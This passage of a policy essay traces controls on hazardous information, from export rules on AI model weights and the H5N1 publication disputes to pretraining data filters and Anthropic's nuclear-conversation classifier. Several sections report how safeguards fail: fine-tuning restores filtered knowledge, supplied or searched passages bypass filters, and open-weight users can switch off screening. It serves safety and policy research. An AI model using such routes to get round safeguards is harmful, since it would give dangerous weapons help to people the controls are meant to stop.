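In January 2025 BIS extended the EAR to the weights of the most advanced AI models. The rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, mainly concerned advanced computer chips but also created a control category for model weights, 4E091, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. Miller & Chevalier, another law firm, says the rule sorted countries into three tiers and gave the easiest access to those that worried officials least. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* also listed a warning sign for companies that rent out computing power: a customer based in certain foreign countries who wants help training a model in the new category.

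Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reported that the control applied to selected closed weights, meaning weights that a developer keeps private. The general exemption in section 734.7 covers published weights. A developer might therefore have needed a licence to send a file of weights to one foreign company, but not to post the same file for every company in the world to download.

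A company could remove its model weights from EAR control by publishing them. This is consistent with how the EAR treat other published technology, and it protects open scientific work on AI. It also means that the strongest protection against release was the developer's own commercial interest in secrecy. Under the Atomic Energy Act, publication does not remove information from control, so if Zhang and Henderson are right that some weights might be Restricted Data, publishing them could be a crime.

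Most companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule, but two days earlier the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and intended to rescind it. In February 2026 BIS sent the White House a final rule for review, apparently to carry out the rescission, but withdrew the final rule in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

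In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the decision not to enforce, announced in 2025, was itself a rule, which the Commerce Department had to submit to Congress before it could take effect. The planned rescission was not yet final, so the original rule, including its control on weights, remained legally in force. Pillsbury, a law firm that advises exporters, wrote that companies had to judge for themselves the risk of ignoring it.

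## The H5N1 papers: when fundamental research produces the hazardous detail

In 2011 two teams of virologists doing unclassified research obtained results that many officials considered dangerous. Ron Fouchier led one team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin, with colleagues in Tokyo. Both teams studied H5N1, a type of bird flu that had killed about 60 per cent of the people known to have caught it. The virus rarely passed between people, and almost everyone known to have caught it had been close to infected birds or contaminated places. The teams investigated whether it could become able to spread through the air between mammals, and both found that certain genetic changes would let it do so between laboratory animals.

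Fouchier submitted his work to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. In *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process*, Charatsis follows the papers through the American and European systems, which treated them very differently.

### Why the earlier lines did not fit

Nobody had classified Fouchier's research, which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded. He had sat on the advisory board for the Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity. Koos van der Bruggen, a political scientist who helped develop that code, said in an interview in Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) that nobody had accused Fouchier of breaking any rule. The rules he had followed were about containing the virus in the laboratory, and the trouble started when he wanted to publish.

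The finding was scientific information about which changes let a virus spread, but it was also what someone who wanted to misuse the research would look for. A physicist in 1945 could explain fission without describing a bomb, so Tolman and Smyth could release the general science and withhold the specifics. The virologists had much less room to do this because the scientific finding was itself the sensitive detail.

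The H5N1 papers could still report that the virus might become transmissible without listing the changes that would make it so, and the American government's advisers tried to have them published that way.

### Publishing the conclusion without the details

In the autumn of 2011 the government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, to review both papers. In December the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out methods and other details that would let a malicious reader repeat the experiments. It wanted to warn the world that H5N1 could cause a pandemic while giving as little help as possible to anyone who hoped to start one. The board's advice was not binding on the scientists or the journals.

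The conclusion was already public, because Fouchier had announced it at a conference in Malta in September. Like the bombing of Hiroshima, the announcement showed other researchers that the result was possible. Fouchier later argued that his methods had been in the scientific literature for years. If so, a well-equipped laboratory that knew of his success might have repeated the work without reading the paper. Two teams had reached similar results at about the same time, which suggests that others could too. But both were expert groups, so their success is weak evidence of how soon a terrorist could have done it, and withholding the details might still have delayed a less capable group considerably.

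A more serious objection was that people trying to prevent a pandemic needed the same details. Laboratories that monitor bird flu, for example, need to know which changes in the virus to look for. In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought together a group of experts that included Fouchier and Kawaoka. According to Charatsis, the group accepted that someone could misuse the findings but urged full publication, because it thought they could help health agencies recognise dangerous strains early and might help researchers develop vaccines.

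The H5N1 details would fail the Energy Department's "principally useful only" test, because they were at least as useful to public health laboratories as to an attacker.

### Sharing with selected recipients

The WHO group discussed a compromise in which journals would print the conclusions and the details would go only to people with a legitimate need for them. It decided that such a system would take time to design and would need wider consultation, probably international. It also judged that publishing the redacted versions was unworkable, so full publication was the only option that was ready.

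*Nature*'s editors reached a similar view in 2012, when they decided as a general policy not to redact key findings or distribute them only to selected readers. Philip Campbell of *Nature* later explained to the National Academies that other scientists can't review a paper properly or build on it without the key data or methods. He also listed questions that selective distribution would raise, including who would hold the data, who would choose the recipients and by what criteria. A public health laboratory or university that received the details would then have to keep them confidential despite having many staff and visitors.

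If Kawaoka's team had agreed to withhold the details, it might also have lost export law's fundamental-research exemption and needed licences to send them to laboratories abroad. H5N1 had spread through Asia, the Middle East and Africa, so many of the laboratories that needed the details most urgently were foreign.

### The reversal of March 2012

The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider the WHO group's opinion and revised versions of both papers. It still thought the papers could be misused, but now concluded that the benefits of publishing them outweighed the risks. A majority supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. The board was more divided over Fouchier's, which Charatsis describes as the more sensitive, and voted 12 to 6 to allow publication after further clarifications.

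It is unclear how much the revised papers differed from the originals. Charatsis infers that the revisions mostly removed certain terms and explained the value of the research more fully. If he is right, the second versions were about as useful to an attacker as the first. The board would then have changed its mind mainly because it saw more benefit in publication and had no practical way to restrict access.

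### The Dutch demand for a licence

The American debate took the Dutch government by surprise, according to slides from an August 2015 meeting in Geneva published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA, 2021). Dutch officials saw an export licence as the only instrument they had. In February 2012 ministers told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, that everyone should have access to the results of tax-funded research, including the data, but that open communication could also spread knowledge that malicious people might misuse. In March they gave the chamber four options: publish everything for everyone, publish everything for a limited group, publish only part, or publish nothing. They added that sending detailed information about the virus outside the European Union required a licence.

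Fouchier at first refused to apply for an export licence because he did not want to create a precedent. "We simply will never apply for an export permit on a scientific manuscript", he said in April, as quoted in CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. He could have faced up to six years in prison for publishing without a licence.

On 23 April ministers held an international expert meeting on the risks and benefits of publication, as they reported to the Tweede Kamer (2012). Fouchier applied for an export licence under protest the next day and received it, without conditions, three days later. *Science* published his paper in June, about a month after Kawaoka's appeared online in *Nature*. The Erasmus Medical Center then went to court to establish that scientists did not need such a licence to publish research.

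### What counts as basic scientific research

The European Union's export regulation listed dangerous pathogens and controlled technology for developing or producing them. Both sides agreed that H5N1 and the related technology were on the list. They disagreed about two exemptions, one for "basic scientific research" and one for information in the public domain.

The regulation defined basic scientific research as work done principally to gain new knowledge of fundamental principles or observable facts, and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". Fouchier argued that he had wanted to understand the genetic principles behind airborne transmission. The Dutch foreign ministry accepted that this overall aim could be called general and fundamental, but said the individual experiments had practical objectives.

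In September 2013 the district court in Haarlem ruled for the government. According to CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*, the court held that making H5N1 airborne was "a practical goal", so the work went beyond basic research. The judges also thought they should read the exemptions narrowly, because the regulation's main purpose was to prevent the spread of weapons of mass destruction. They accepted that licensing could delay scientific papers but gave more weight to controlling sensitive information.

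The court's idea of a practical goal is hard to apply consistently, because most experiments require a scientist to make something happen. A physicist who wants to learn how a metal behaves at very low temperatures first has to cool it, which is a practical task, but few people would call the research applied. If each practical step made research applied, very little laboratory work would qualify as basic. The court probably would not have applied its reasoning to the metal experiment, since nobody fears the result. The danger of Fouchier's finding seems to have influenced how the judges described his aim, although the definition does not mention danger.

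Fouchier had weakened his case by also promoting the work's practical benefits for monitoring outbreaks and developing vaccines and drugs, which Van der Bruggen found inconsistent. But scientists who apply for public money usually have to explain how their research could be useful, and an exemption for research with no practical aim gives them a reason to tell export officials the opposite.

The European wording came from the *Frascati Manual*, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development wrote to help countries count research spending and staff consistently, not to identify dangerous results. The manual also describes "oriented" basic research, which scientists pursue because they expect it to help solve present or future problems. Fouchier's work arguably fits that description, but the regulation did not include the category.

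### Known methods, new results

Fouchier argued that the public-domain exemption applied because he had used published methods and existing knowledge about influenza. Morland had made a similar argument in the *Progressive* case, and the Dutch court answered much as Judge Warren had. It said that although the methods were known, Fouchier's team had taken steps and made choices that led to entirely new results.

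The court was right that the results were new. As the ministry had pointed out, two leading journals would hardly have accepted the papers otherwise. But the regulation's exemption covered information that "has been made available", so it can rarely protect a paper that has not yet been published. An author may need a licence to publish a finding that concerns a listed pathogen and does not count as basic research. Only after publication can everyone else use the finding freely. Bernstein complained of a similar problem in the ITAR.

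Licensing also fits publication poorly because an exporter normally knows who will receive the goods. Dutch officials treated Fouchier as the exporter, since he could withdraw the paper, and its submission to an American journal as the export. Van der Bruggen thought a paper in a Dutch-owned Dutch journal would formally need no licence, even though readers around the world might have it within minutes. Licensing every relevant paper would also be a lot of work. The European Society for Virology estimated that Dutch scientists alone published about 100 papers a year containing information on listed pathogens.

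### An appeal decided on procedure

In July 2015 the Amsterdam appeal court annulled the district court's decision, holding that the district court should never have heard the case. Fouchier had received permission to publish everything he wanted, so winning could not have improved his position, and the appeal court would not rule merely because a ruling might matter in later cases. It therefore did not decide whether his work was basic research or whether the government had been wrong to require a licence.

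The annulment therefore removed the only judgment on the exemption without replacing it. The Dutch government believed the litigation had vindicated its approach. Van der Bruggen said that scientists and their lawyer also thought they still had to ask for a licence, and that anyone who objected should go to court before applying. That is poor advice for a scientist who is short of time, because a lawsuit can take years, whereas Fouchier got his licence in three days.

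### One paper under two sets of rules

The United States and the European Union both control technology for listed pathogens, but their exemptions would produce different results for Fouchier's paper. The table compares the European regulation at the time with the current EAR.

| | European regulation | EAR |
|---|---|---|
| Is technology for the virus on a control list? | Yes | Yes |
| What does the research exemption depend on? | The scientist's aim | Freedom to publish, intention to publish and no accepted restrictions |
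| Does an intention to publish help? | No; information must already be public | Yes |
| Does the danger of the result matter? | Not in the definition, but it influenced the court | No |
| Probable result for the paper | Licence required, on the district court's reasoning | No licence required |

Kawaoka's paper reported the same general kind of finding as Fouchier's, but the American government did not use export law to stop it. The American rule is more predictable than the European one, under which Fouchier could not have known in advance how a court would judge his aims. The European rule let Dutch officials delay a paper while they considered the risk, but only because the journal was outside the European Union. American export rules have a similar gap for exchanges between citizens at home.

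### Moving the decision to the experiment

The debate over the H5N1 papers began after the results already existed, and several scientists concluded that the important decision should come earlier. A Dutch academy committee on which van der Bruggen worked advised considering possible misuse when researchers apply for funding and throughout the research. It also proposed a permanent commission to advise scientists, but the Dutch government rejected that proposal in October 2014. The microbiologist Michael Imperiale told the National Academies that editors and reviewers lacked the training to identify dangerous papers, and that funding agencies should identify risky projects at the start.

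American policy had begun to move in this direction in 2012. The National Academies describe rules that required extra oversight for federally funded projects involving both one of 15 listed agents or toxins and one of seven kinds of experiment. Several speakers at the Academies' meetings thought these lists were both too broad and too narrow, because they could cover harmless work and would exclude dangerous work on an unlisted microbe.

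In 2024 the government issued a new policy on such research, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), NIH withdrew its notice on carrying out the policy after President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 that month. The order suspended federally funded research that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function" (research that makes a biological agent more dangerous) and called for a replacement policy within months. Reason (2025) reported that September that the deadlines had passed without one.

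The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026. It has no list of agents. Research on any biological agent counts as dangerous gain-of-function if it meets two conditions:

- It seeks or achieves at least one of seven outcomes, or carries a substantial risk of doing so. They include making an agent more harmful or transmissible, changing which hosts it infects and re-creating an extinct one.
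- It could have "significant negative societal consequences", for example for public health, farming or national security.

Both conditions matter because the outcomes are broad. For example, making a mild plant virus last longer in storage increases its stability, which is one of the outcomes, but this is dangerous gain-of-function research only if serious harm could follow.

The government will not fund research that meets both conditions. If a project might meet them, an independent body must review it and recommend whether to fund it. If an experiment unexpectedly seems to meet them, scientists must stop work and notify officials within 24 hours. This rule partly addresses unexpected results like Fouchier's, which surprised even his own team, but scientists who stop at that point may already know the dangerous fact.

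In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson (2026), a virologist and longtime critic of experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's, reads the policy as banning them and welcomes that. Other specialists, quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), fear that the restrictions will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. The WHO group made a related argument in 2012, that the H5N1 findings could improve surveillance.

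The ban applies only to federal funding. Institutions that receive federal funding must report privately funded work of this kind, but according to the policy, stopping that work altogether would require legislation. The Atomic Energy Act already applies to private research.

The policy is not yet fully in operation. NIH announced on 28 July, in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), that paused projects would stay paused until it had set its own requirements. The policy gives agencies until mid-October to set up the review body and until mid-November to issue guidance to institutions.

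### Agent, experiment or information

The current funding rules depend mainly on the experiment and what it might do to an agent. The agent's identity matters only as part of that judgement. The 2026 policy does not change export controls, which still start from listed agents, so an American team can generally still publish a sensitive result without an export licence.

Information has a smaller and less certain role in the funding rules. The policy includes "an information hazard" among the serious consequences that can make research dangerous, but it does not define the term. A reviewer could therefore reject a project partly because of what readers might learn from it. The government may also make limits on sharing information a condition of funding. If those limits mean the researchers are no longer free to publish, the results could lose their export-control exemption. Institutions must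 avoid releasing information that compromises national security, but the policy has no test for identifying such information. It only suggests that journals consider stricter review for certain papers.

The policy also treats purely computational work more leniently. Scientists may use software to design new forms of biological agents without breaching the ban, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern. The policy applies in full if they propose to create the agent in a laboratory, so a computer file describing a dangerous virus can fall outside the ban even when making the virus would not. The White House is to convene a group to monitor research that combines biology and AI. Separate proposals would apply to the information itself, by grading biological data before developers train AI models on it.

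## Pretraining filters: drawing a similar line in AI training data

Developers use pretraining filters to keep hazardous information out of their language models without restricting people's access to it. They want a model that can explain how viruses spread but cannot help anyone make a virus spread faster.

Companies have published little about how they filter pretraining data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) noted that some leading developers had mentioned filtering, but none had explained precisely what they removed, how they removed it, or how they judged the result. Most of the public evidence on filtering comes from fairly small models that researchers trained to study it.

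### Anthropic's experiment with weapons text

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's attempt to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. The researchers compared six ways of detecting this information. The method that used the least compute was a list of suspicious names. One of those that used the most was a large language model that checked each document against written rules. These rules, which the researchers called a constitution, served much the same purpose as a classification guide.

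They had no labelled documents to test these methods on, so they used their model Claude to write some. It wrote the harmless ones as answers to ordinary chemistry and biology questions, and the harmful ones as answers to questions from WMDP, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction. The large model achieved an F1 score of 0.96. This score combines the share of hazardous documents that a filter catches with the share of flagged documents that are hazardous, and a perfect filter scores 1. Running the large model over the entire training text would have cost too much, so they used a much smaller one, trained on labelled examples, which scored 0.94.

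They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered text and the other on the same number of filtered documents. Accuracy on the hazardous questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, which they describe as a 33 per cent relative reduction. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25 per cent. Filtering therefore reduced the margin above guessing by a third, from 8.7 to 5.8 percentage points.

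Subtracting the guesses is reasonable, since no filter can remove the marks a model gets by luck. But it makes a small change sound large, because the filtered model answered only about three fewer questions in every hundred correctly. Each score also had a margin of 0.4 points, so the relative reduction could be as small as 25 per cent or as large as 41 if both scores were off by that much in opposite directions. The unfiltered model also knew little about the subject, so the filter had little knowledge to remove.

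At the filter setting they chose, Chen and colleagues found no significant loss of performance in prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge, or ordinary chemistry and biology. When they filtered more aggressively, performance fell mainly in chemistry and biology.

A filter's test scores may not predict how well it works on real training data. When the researchers added the large model as a second check, the filter stopped working, and the model trained on the filtered data answered the hazardous questions slightly more accurately than the unfiltered model. They suspect that real documents differ from the ones Claude wrote, and that a written definition of harm misses distinctions that a classifier can learn from examples.

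### *Deep Ignorance*: a word list, then a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (weights). They counted a document as hazardous if it resembled the 24,453 scientific papers that WMDP's creators had collected. They call the papers' contents "biothreat proxy knowledge", meaning facts related to biological weapons but harmless enough to use in a public test. One sample question concerns the airborne transmission of H5N1 in a mammal, the subject of Fouchier's and Kawaoka's papers. A developer might therefore now withhold from a model research that two journals published in full.

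The filter's first stage used a word list. Another language model extracted scientific terms from the hazardous papers, and the researchers kept 6,178 that were much more common there than in general text. Some were still fairly ordinary, such as "bioinformatics". The filter flagged any document containing at least two of the terms. In the second stage, a small classifier read the flagged documents, and those it scored as harmless went back into the training data.

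The word list alone removed 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training. Adding the classifier on a lenient setting reduced the share to 0.94 per cent. The researchers replaced the removed documents with ones that the list had flagged but the classifier had approved, so that the models still trained on a similar amount of science. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 processors. The main training set had about 410 million documents, and the Los Alamos reviewers of 1973 would have needed about 95 years to read that many at their pace.

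The table shows the percentage of correct answers on each test. In the multiple-choice test, the model could compare the four options. In the completion test, the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately. Random guessing would score about 25 per cent on either test.

| Filter | Hazardous knowledge, multiple choice | Hazardous knowledge, completion | General knowledge |
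|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Word list throughout | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| Word list and classifier throughout | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 |
| Word list first, classifier added for the final stage | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 |

By Anthropic's method of calculation, the filters removed 42 to 50 per cent of the hazardous knowledge measured by the multiple-choice test and nearly all of that measured by the completion test. General knowledge scores fell by less than two points. The gap between the two tests suggests that the models could still use clues in the answer options, even though O'Brien and colleagues had discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In the original biology test, always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent.

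O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether someone could put the knowledge back. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further on text of their choice, which is called fine-tuning. Safeguards added after pretraining have usually failed within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned the filtered models for 10,000 steps, using about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of hazardous text. The models regained some knowledge but stayed well below the unfiltered one. However, the attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and a determined group could run a much longer one.

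The filter gave no protection when the researchers supplied the information. They wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and let the models read the relevant abstract before answering. The filtered models did well because they could still read and use facts they hadn't learned in training. A separate technique, which disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous topics, helped prevent models from using the supplied information. But no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together.

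O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on scientific knowledge because precise facts come from a small subset of documents. If so, filtering should work best on technical specifics and worst on general principles, which appear in thousands of textbooks and articles.

The researchers released their models and code but withheld the documents they had removed from the training data. The Energy Department had been similarly cautious about the reading list from the Nth Country Experiment.

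### Removing words instead of documents

A filter that removes whole documents has the same problem as a reviewer who finds one sensitive paragraph in a long report. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. If a farming article mentions food poisoning in passing, their method should cut a few words and leave the rest.

The researchers could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so they tested whether they could remove medical knowledge while keeping the neighbouring subject of biology. A classifier labelled each token using the words on both sides, which helps to distinguish medical uses of "virus" from computing ones. In one version, the model read the medical words but did not learn to predict them, and in another, a placeholder replaced them.

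When the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was trained with placeholders, it predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. Removing whole documents instead reduced the equivalent computation only about thirtyfold. These ratios compare training computation, not how much the models knew. The model trained with placeholders scored around chance on two medical examinations, lost a little ability in biology, and showed no noticeable loss in other sciences.

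When Rathi and Radford deliberately mislabelled some tokens, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. They could compensate by filtering more aggressively and training larger models, but the models' ordinary abilities then declined too.

Medicine is also easier to filter out than weapons information, because it is a broad subject with a distinctive vocabulary and the researchers wanted to remove all of it. A developer who wants to keep virology but remove the parts that would help an attacker has to draw a line inside a subject, where hazardous and harmless passages use the same words.

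### Errors in a million documents

Suppose a training set contains one million documents, of which 1,000 (0.1 per cent) are hazardous. The table shows what three invented filters would do.

| | Strict | Middle | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of hazardous documents caught | 98% | 95% | 80% |
| Share of harmless documents wrongly flagged | 8% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Hazardous documents removed | 980 | 950 | 800 |
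| Hazardous documents missed | 20 | 50 | 200 |
| Harmless documents removed | 79,920 | 9,990 | 999 |
| Share of removed documents that are hazardous | 1.2% | 8.7% | 44% |

The middle filter wrongly removes only one harmless document in a hundred, yet more than nine-tenths of what it removes is harmless. Its F1 score would be about 0.97 in a test with equal numbers of hazardous and harmless documents, but about 0.16 on the million documents, because harmless ones outnumber hazardous ones there by 999 to 1. The scores of 0.94 and 0.96 in Anthropic's experiment therefore don't show how much harmless text those filters would remove from a real training set.

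In a test on labelled documents, O'Brien and colleagues' word list caught 98 per cent of the hazardous ones, but their other figures for that test imply that it also flagged just over half of the harmless ones, many of which were biology papers. It flagged only 8.42 per cent of documents in the whole training set, which is mostly about other subjects.

Suppose 20,000 of the million documents in the worked example are ordinary biology, and that they account for four-fifths of the middle filter's false alarms. The filter would then remove 40 per cent of the biology, but a developer who checked only the overall figure would see just a 1 per cent loss of harmless text.

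False alarms still matter less here than in government reviews. They do not take up a reviewer's time, people can still read the removed documents, and the developer can often find other text on the same subject. This is why O'Brien and colleagues could use such a crude list with so little loss of general knowledge in the model.

### The dispute over narrow and broad removal

Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, later explained why the company did not think filtering was the right approach to chemical and biological weapons. He acknowledged that filtering is appealing because users cannot trick a model into revealing dangerous information it never learned, and thieves who steal the weights do not get that information either.

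But Wei reported that removing only specific information, such as text directly about these weapons, had relatively small effects on what models could do. Broader removal had mixed results. He thought more research might improve those results, but that success would probably require removing a very broad range of biology and chemistry, which would make models much less useful to scientists. He preferred classifiers that screen conversations, because the company can easily update them. He did not rule out filtering out training data on subjects with little legitimate use.

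Wei's account is compatible with Anthropic's published experiment, since a fall of 2.9 percentage points is relatively small. However, he gave no figures and did not say whether he meant that experiment.

One of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers replied that people needed more evidence before turning against filtering. The researcher asked whether Anthropic had filtered with a simple word list or in several stages, and whether it had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on similar subjects. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, adding more general biology had made up for most of the damage to ordinary knowledge. The researcher also asked whether Anthropic had tested models on textbook facts or realistic tasks, and whether it had run the broad experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

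These are fair questions, and the answers could change how much weight Wei's report deserves. But the *Deep Ignorance* results do not refute him, because they come from tests of factual recall, and he was concerned with whether a model could help someone in practice. If a capable model can work out the specifics from general chemistry and biology, a filter could lower its recall scores without preventing it from giving that help.

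The researcher also suggested a way to avoid choosing between safety and science. A developer could train a model on filtered text and release it to more than 99 per cent of users, then train a copy further on the removed text and offer it only to registered users, such as biologists. This would limit access to the specialist model much as a security clearance limits access to documents. It would not work the same way for open-weight models, because a developer who publishes the specialist version loses control over who uses it.

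### Scaling results and removable modules

Training and running several versions of a large model is expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to get several versions from one training run. The model had a large general part and four small modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare type of computer code. Training on virology text always changed the virology module but only sometimes changed the general part. The developer could later switch off any module. In the paper's five-version setting, this cost a fifth as much as training five filtered models.

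The nuclear text came from the Energy Department's public research repository and openly available papers. The module therefore held general nuclear physics, most of which the department would presume unclassified. Like Rathi and Radford, Roland and colleagues removed a whole subject instead of only its dangerous details.

They also compared filtered and unfiltered models ranging from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As the models grew, the gap between them widened on the removed subjects and stayed small on the others. Rathi and Radford found the same trend on medicine. Both results are evidence against the idea that larger models fill in whatever a filter removes, at least at these sizes. But both studies measured the trend by how well models predict text. Roland and colleagues also tested recovery with only about half a million tokens of further training, far less than O'Brien and colleagues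 used.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a method of moving hazardous knowledge into removable parts of an existing model. The side effects of removing those parts fell mostly on knowledge of adjacent subjects, and general ability stayed intact. This result is consistent with both sides of the dispute over filtering. It suggests that a developer can protect the model's general usefulness, as the *Deep Ignorance* researcher argued, but that the biologists and chemists whom Wei worried about may still lose something.

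*DETER* (2026) combines filtering with training that pushes the model away from the removed subject. It also uses medicine as a substitute for hazardous subjects, in models of up to about a billion parameters, and states that its trends may not hold for hazardous abilities or larger models.

### The nuclear classifier

Anthropic built a classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) that screens conversations with Claude for content related to nuclear weapons. It does not remove anything from the training text, so the model keeps whatever it has learned. The classifier also runs only on the company's own systems, so it would give no protection if someone stole the model's weights.

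Officials needed to keep nuclear information secret, and Anthropic needed to protect its users' privacy, so neither could simply share what it had with the other. According to Anthropic, NNSA staff used what they had learned from testing Claude to list indicators that distinguish possible weapons development from discussions of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They wrote the list at a classification level that let them share it with the company.

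Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. To test it, the company invented conversations, more than 300 according to FedScoop, and officials checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

Officials could convey the boundary this way because they judged whether a conversation was worrying, not whether its technical statements were true. In the *Progressive* case, by contrast, government witnesses had to confirm that Morland's description was basically right. The indicators may still reveal what worries officials, as a classification guide would. Anthropic's public account does not reproduce them.

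In the test, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the concerning conversations, flagged none of the harmless ones and was right 96.2 per cent of the time overall. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the test conversations were concerning, so if there were about 300 in total, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags almost 4 per cent of harmless conversations would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them.

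False alarms matter more in real use, where few people ask about building nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that Anthropic first ran the classifier on a limited amount of Claude's traffic. The classifier raised some false alarms, for example about conversations on events in the Middle East. Anthropic corrected them with a second step that summarises several flagged conversations together to supply context that a single conversation lacks. Anthropic also says the classifier caught the company's own testers, who did not know it was running.

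### Grading biological data

Some AI models learn from DNA and protein sequences instead of prose. Keyword filters don't work on this data, so developers leave out the sequences of dangerous organisms. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model and the best-studied example, excluded certain viral genomes from its training data.

Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes a joint study that found harmful knowledge may persist in these models despite filtering. Scale Labs' *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports that researchers could in some cases recover the excluded knowledge quickly by fine-tuning. They could also detect useful signals in a model's internal activity without retraining it. One explanation is that viruses share enough biology with permitted organisms for a model to learn part of what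 developers tried to withhold.

The study does not rule out that filtering had some effect. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that nobody knows how Evo 2 would have performed without the filter. It addresses this gap for protein models by comparing models of several sizes trained with different levels of filtering and measuring how much computation it takes to restore the lost ability.

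Proposals made in 2026 to grade biological data by hazard would give developers a common standard, with stricter conditions for more dangerous data. Export law similarly lists pathogens, but an organism's name doesn't reliably indicate what a model can learn from data about it. A model could learn much more from a measurement of how changes to a virus affect its spread than from another copy of its genome. Graders would have to predict what future models could learn from the data, and experts on that data may disagree.

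A grade would also have to cover later training. If a developer excludes a dangerous dataset from pretraining but anyone can download it, a user can still fine-tune an open-weight model on it. Grading could therefore be more effective for new data than for sequences that have been in public databases for years.

### What a model can infer or look up

The first danger is that a better model may learn more from the documents a filter misses. Suppose a hazardous fact appears in ten documents and a filter has a 95 per cent chance of catching each one, independently of the others. The chance that at least one gets through is about 40 per cent. A small model may need to see a fact many times before it can use it, so one missed document might do little harm. A model that learns from one or two examples would need a much better filter. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*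 (2026) lists as unresolved whether larger models, which learn more from each example, will need more extensive filtering.

A model might also work out the removed information from harmless text. This is the same problem as compilations, except that a model, rather than an expert, combines the harmless pieces. The same review cites a "surprising ability" of language models to infer general knowledge from scattered pieces of training data. It leaves open whether models can, in practice, develop dangerous abilities from documents that a filter approved.

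A model's reasoning ability therefore affects what a developer can safely leave in the training data. Tolman and Smyth could fix their standard at fifteen scientists working for a year, but a model's ability to make discoveries changes with each generation. Developers must also choose the filter before they train the model and know how well it will reason. General principles and scattered hints that were safe for one model might let its successor work out the specifics that the filter removed. The developer would then have to remove more general science or accept weaker protection.

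Rathi and Radford think the favourable trend with model size could reverse, because very capable models might learn from the few samples that slip through or from examples supplied by a search tool. They call for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters. Wei's report from inside Anthropic is the main hint that filtering works less well than hoped in practice, but without published measurements nobody can tell whether the cause was the models' reasoning, the design of the filter or the choice of tests.

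Search is a more immediate problem, because a model with search can look up what was filtered out of its training data. Wei expected filtering to become less useful as models do more of their own research. He said Anthropic had also tried filtering this kind of data, but that it did not give enough assurance against misuse. The open-book test in *Deep Ignorance* supports him, since the filtered models answered well when given the right abstract.

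O'Brien and colleagues reply that a model adds little in such cases, because a person could use the same search tool directly. This argument is persuasive when one page contains the answer, but less so when someone has to find a dozen technical papers, judge which are reliable and combine them. Few people can do that, and a capable model might be able to. The model would then supply the skill that Judge Warren saw in Morland's selection of open sources.

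A company that runs its own model can limit what the model retrieves. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving it access to databases of sensitive knowledge only when it is working for trusted users. Rathi and Radford say filtering also helps with screening, because a model that lacks the knowledge must reason about the subject at length, which gives a classifier more text in which to recognise a dangerous request. Neither limiting retrieval nor screening helps with an open-weight model on someone else's computer, because the user controls the search tool and can switch off the screening.

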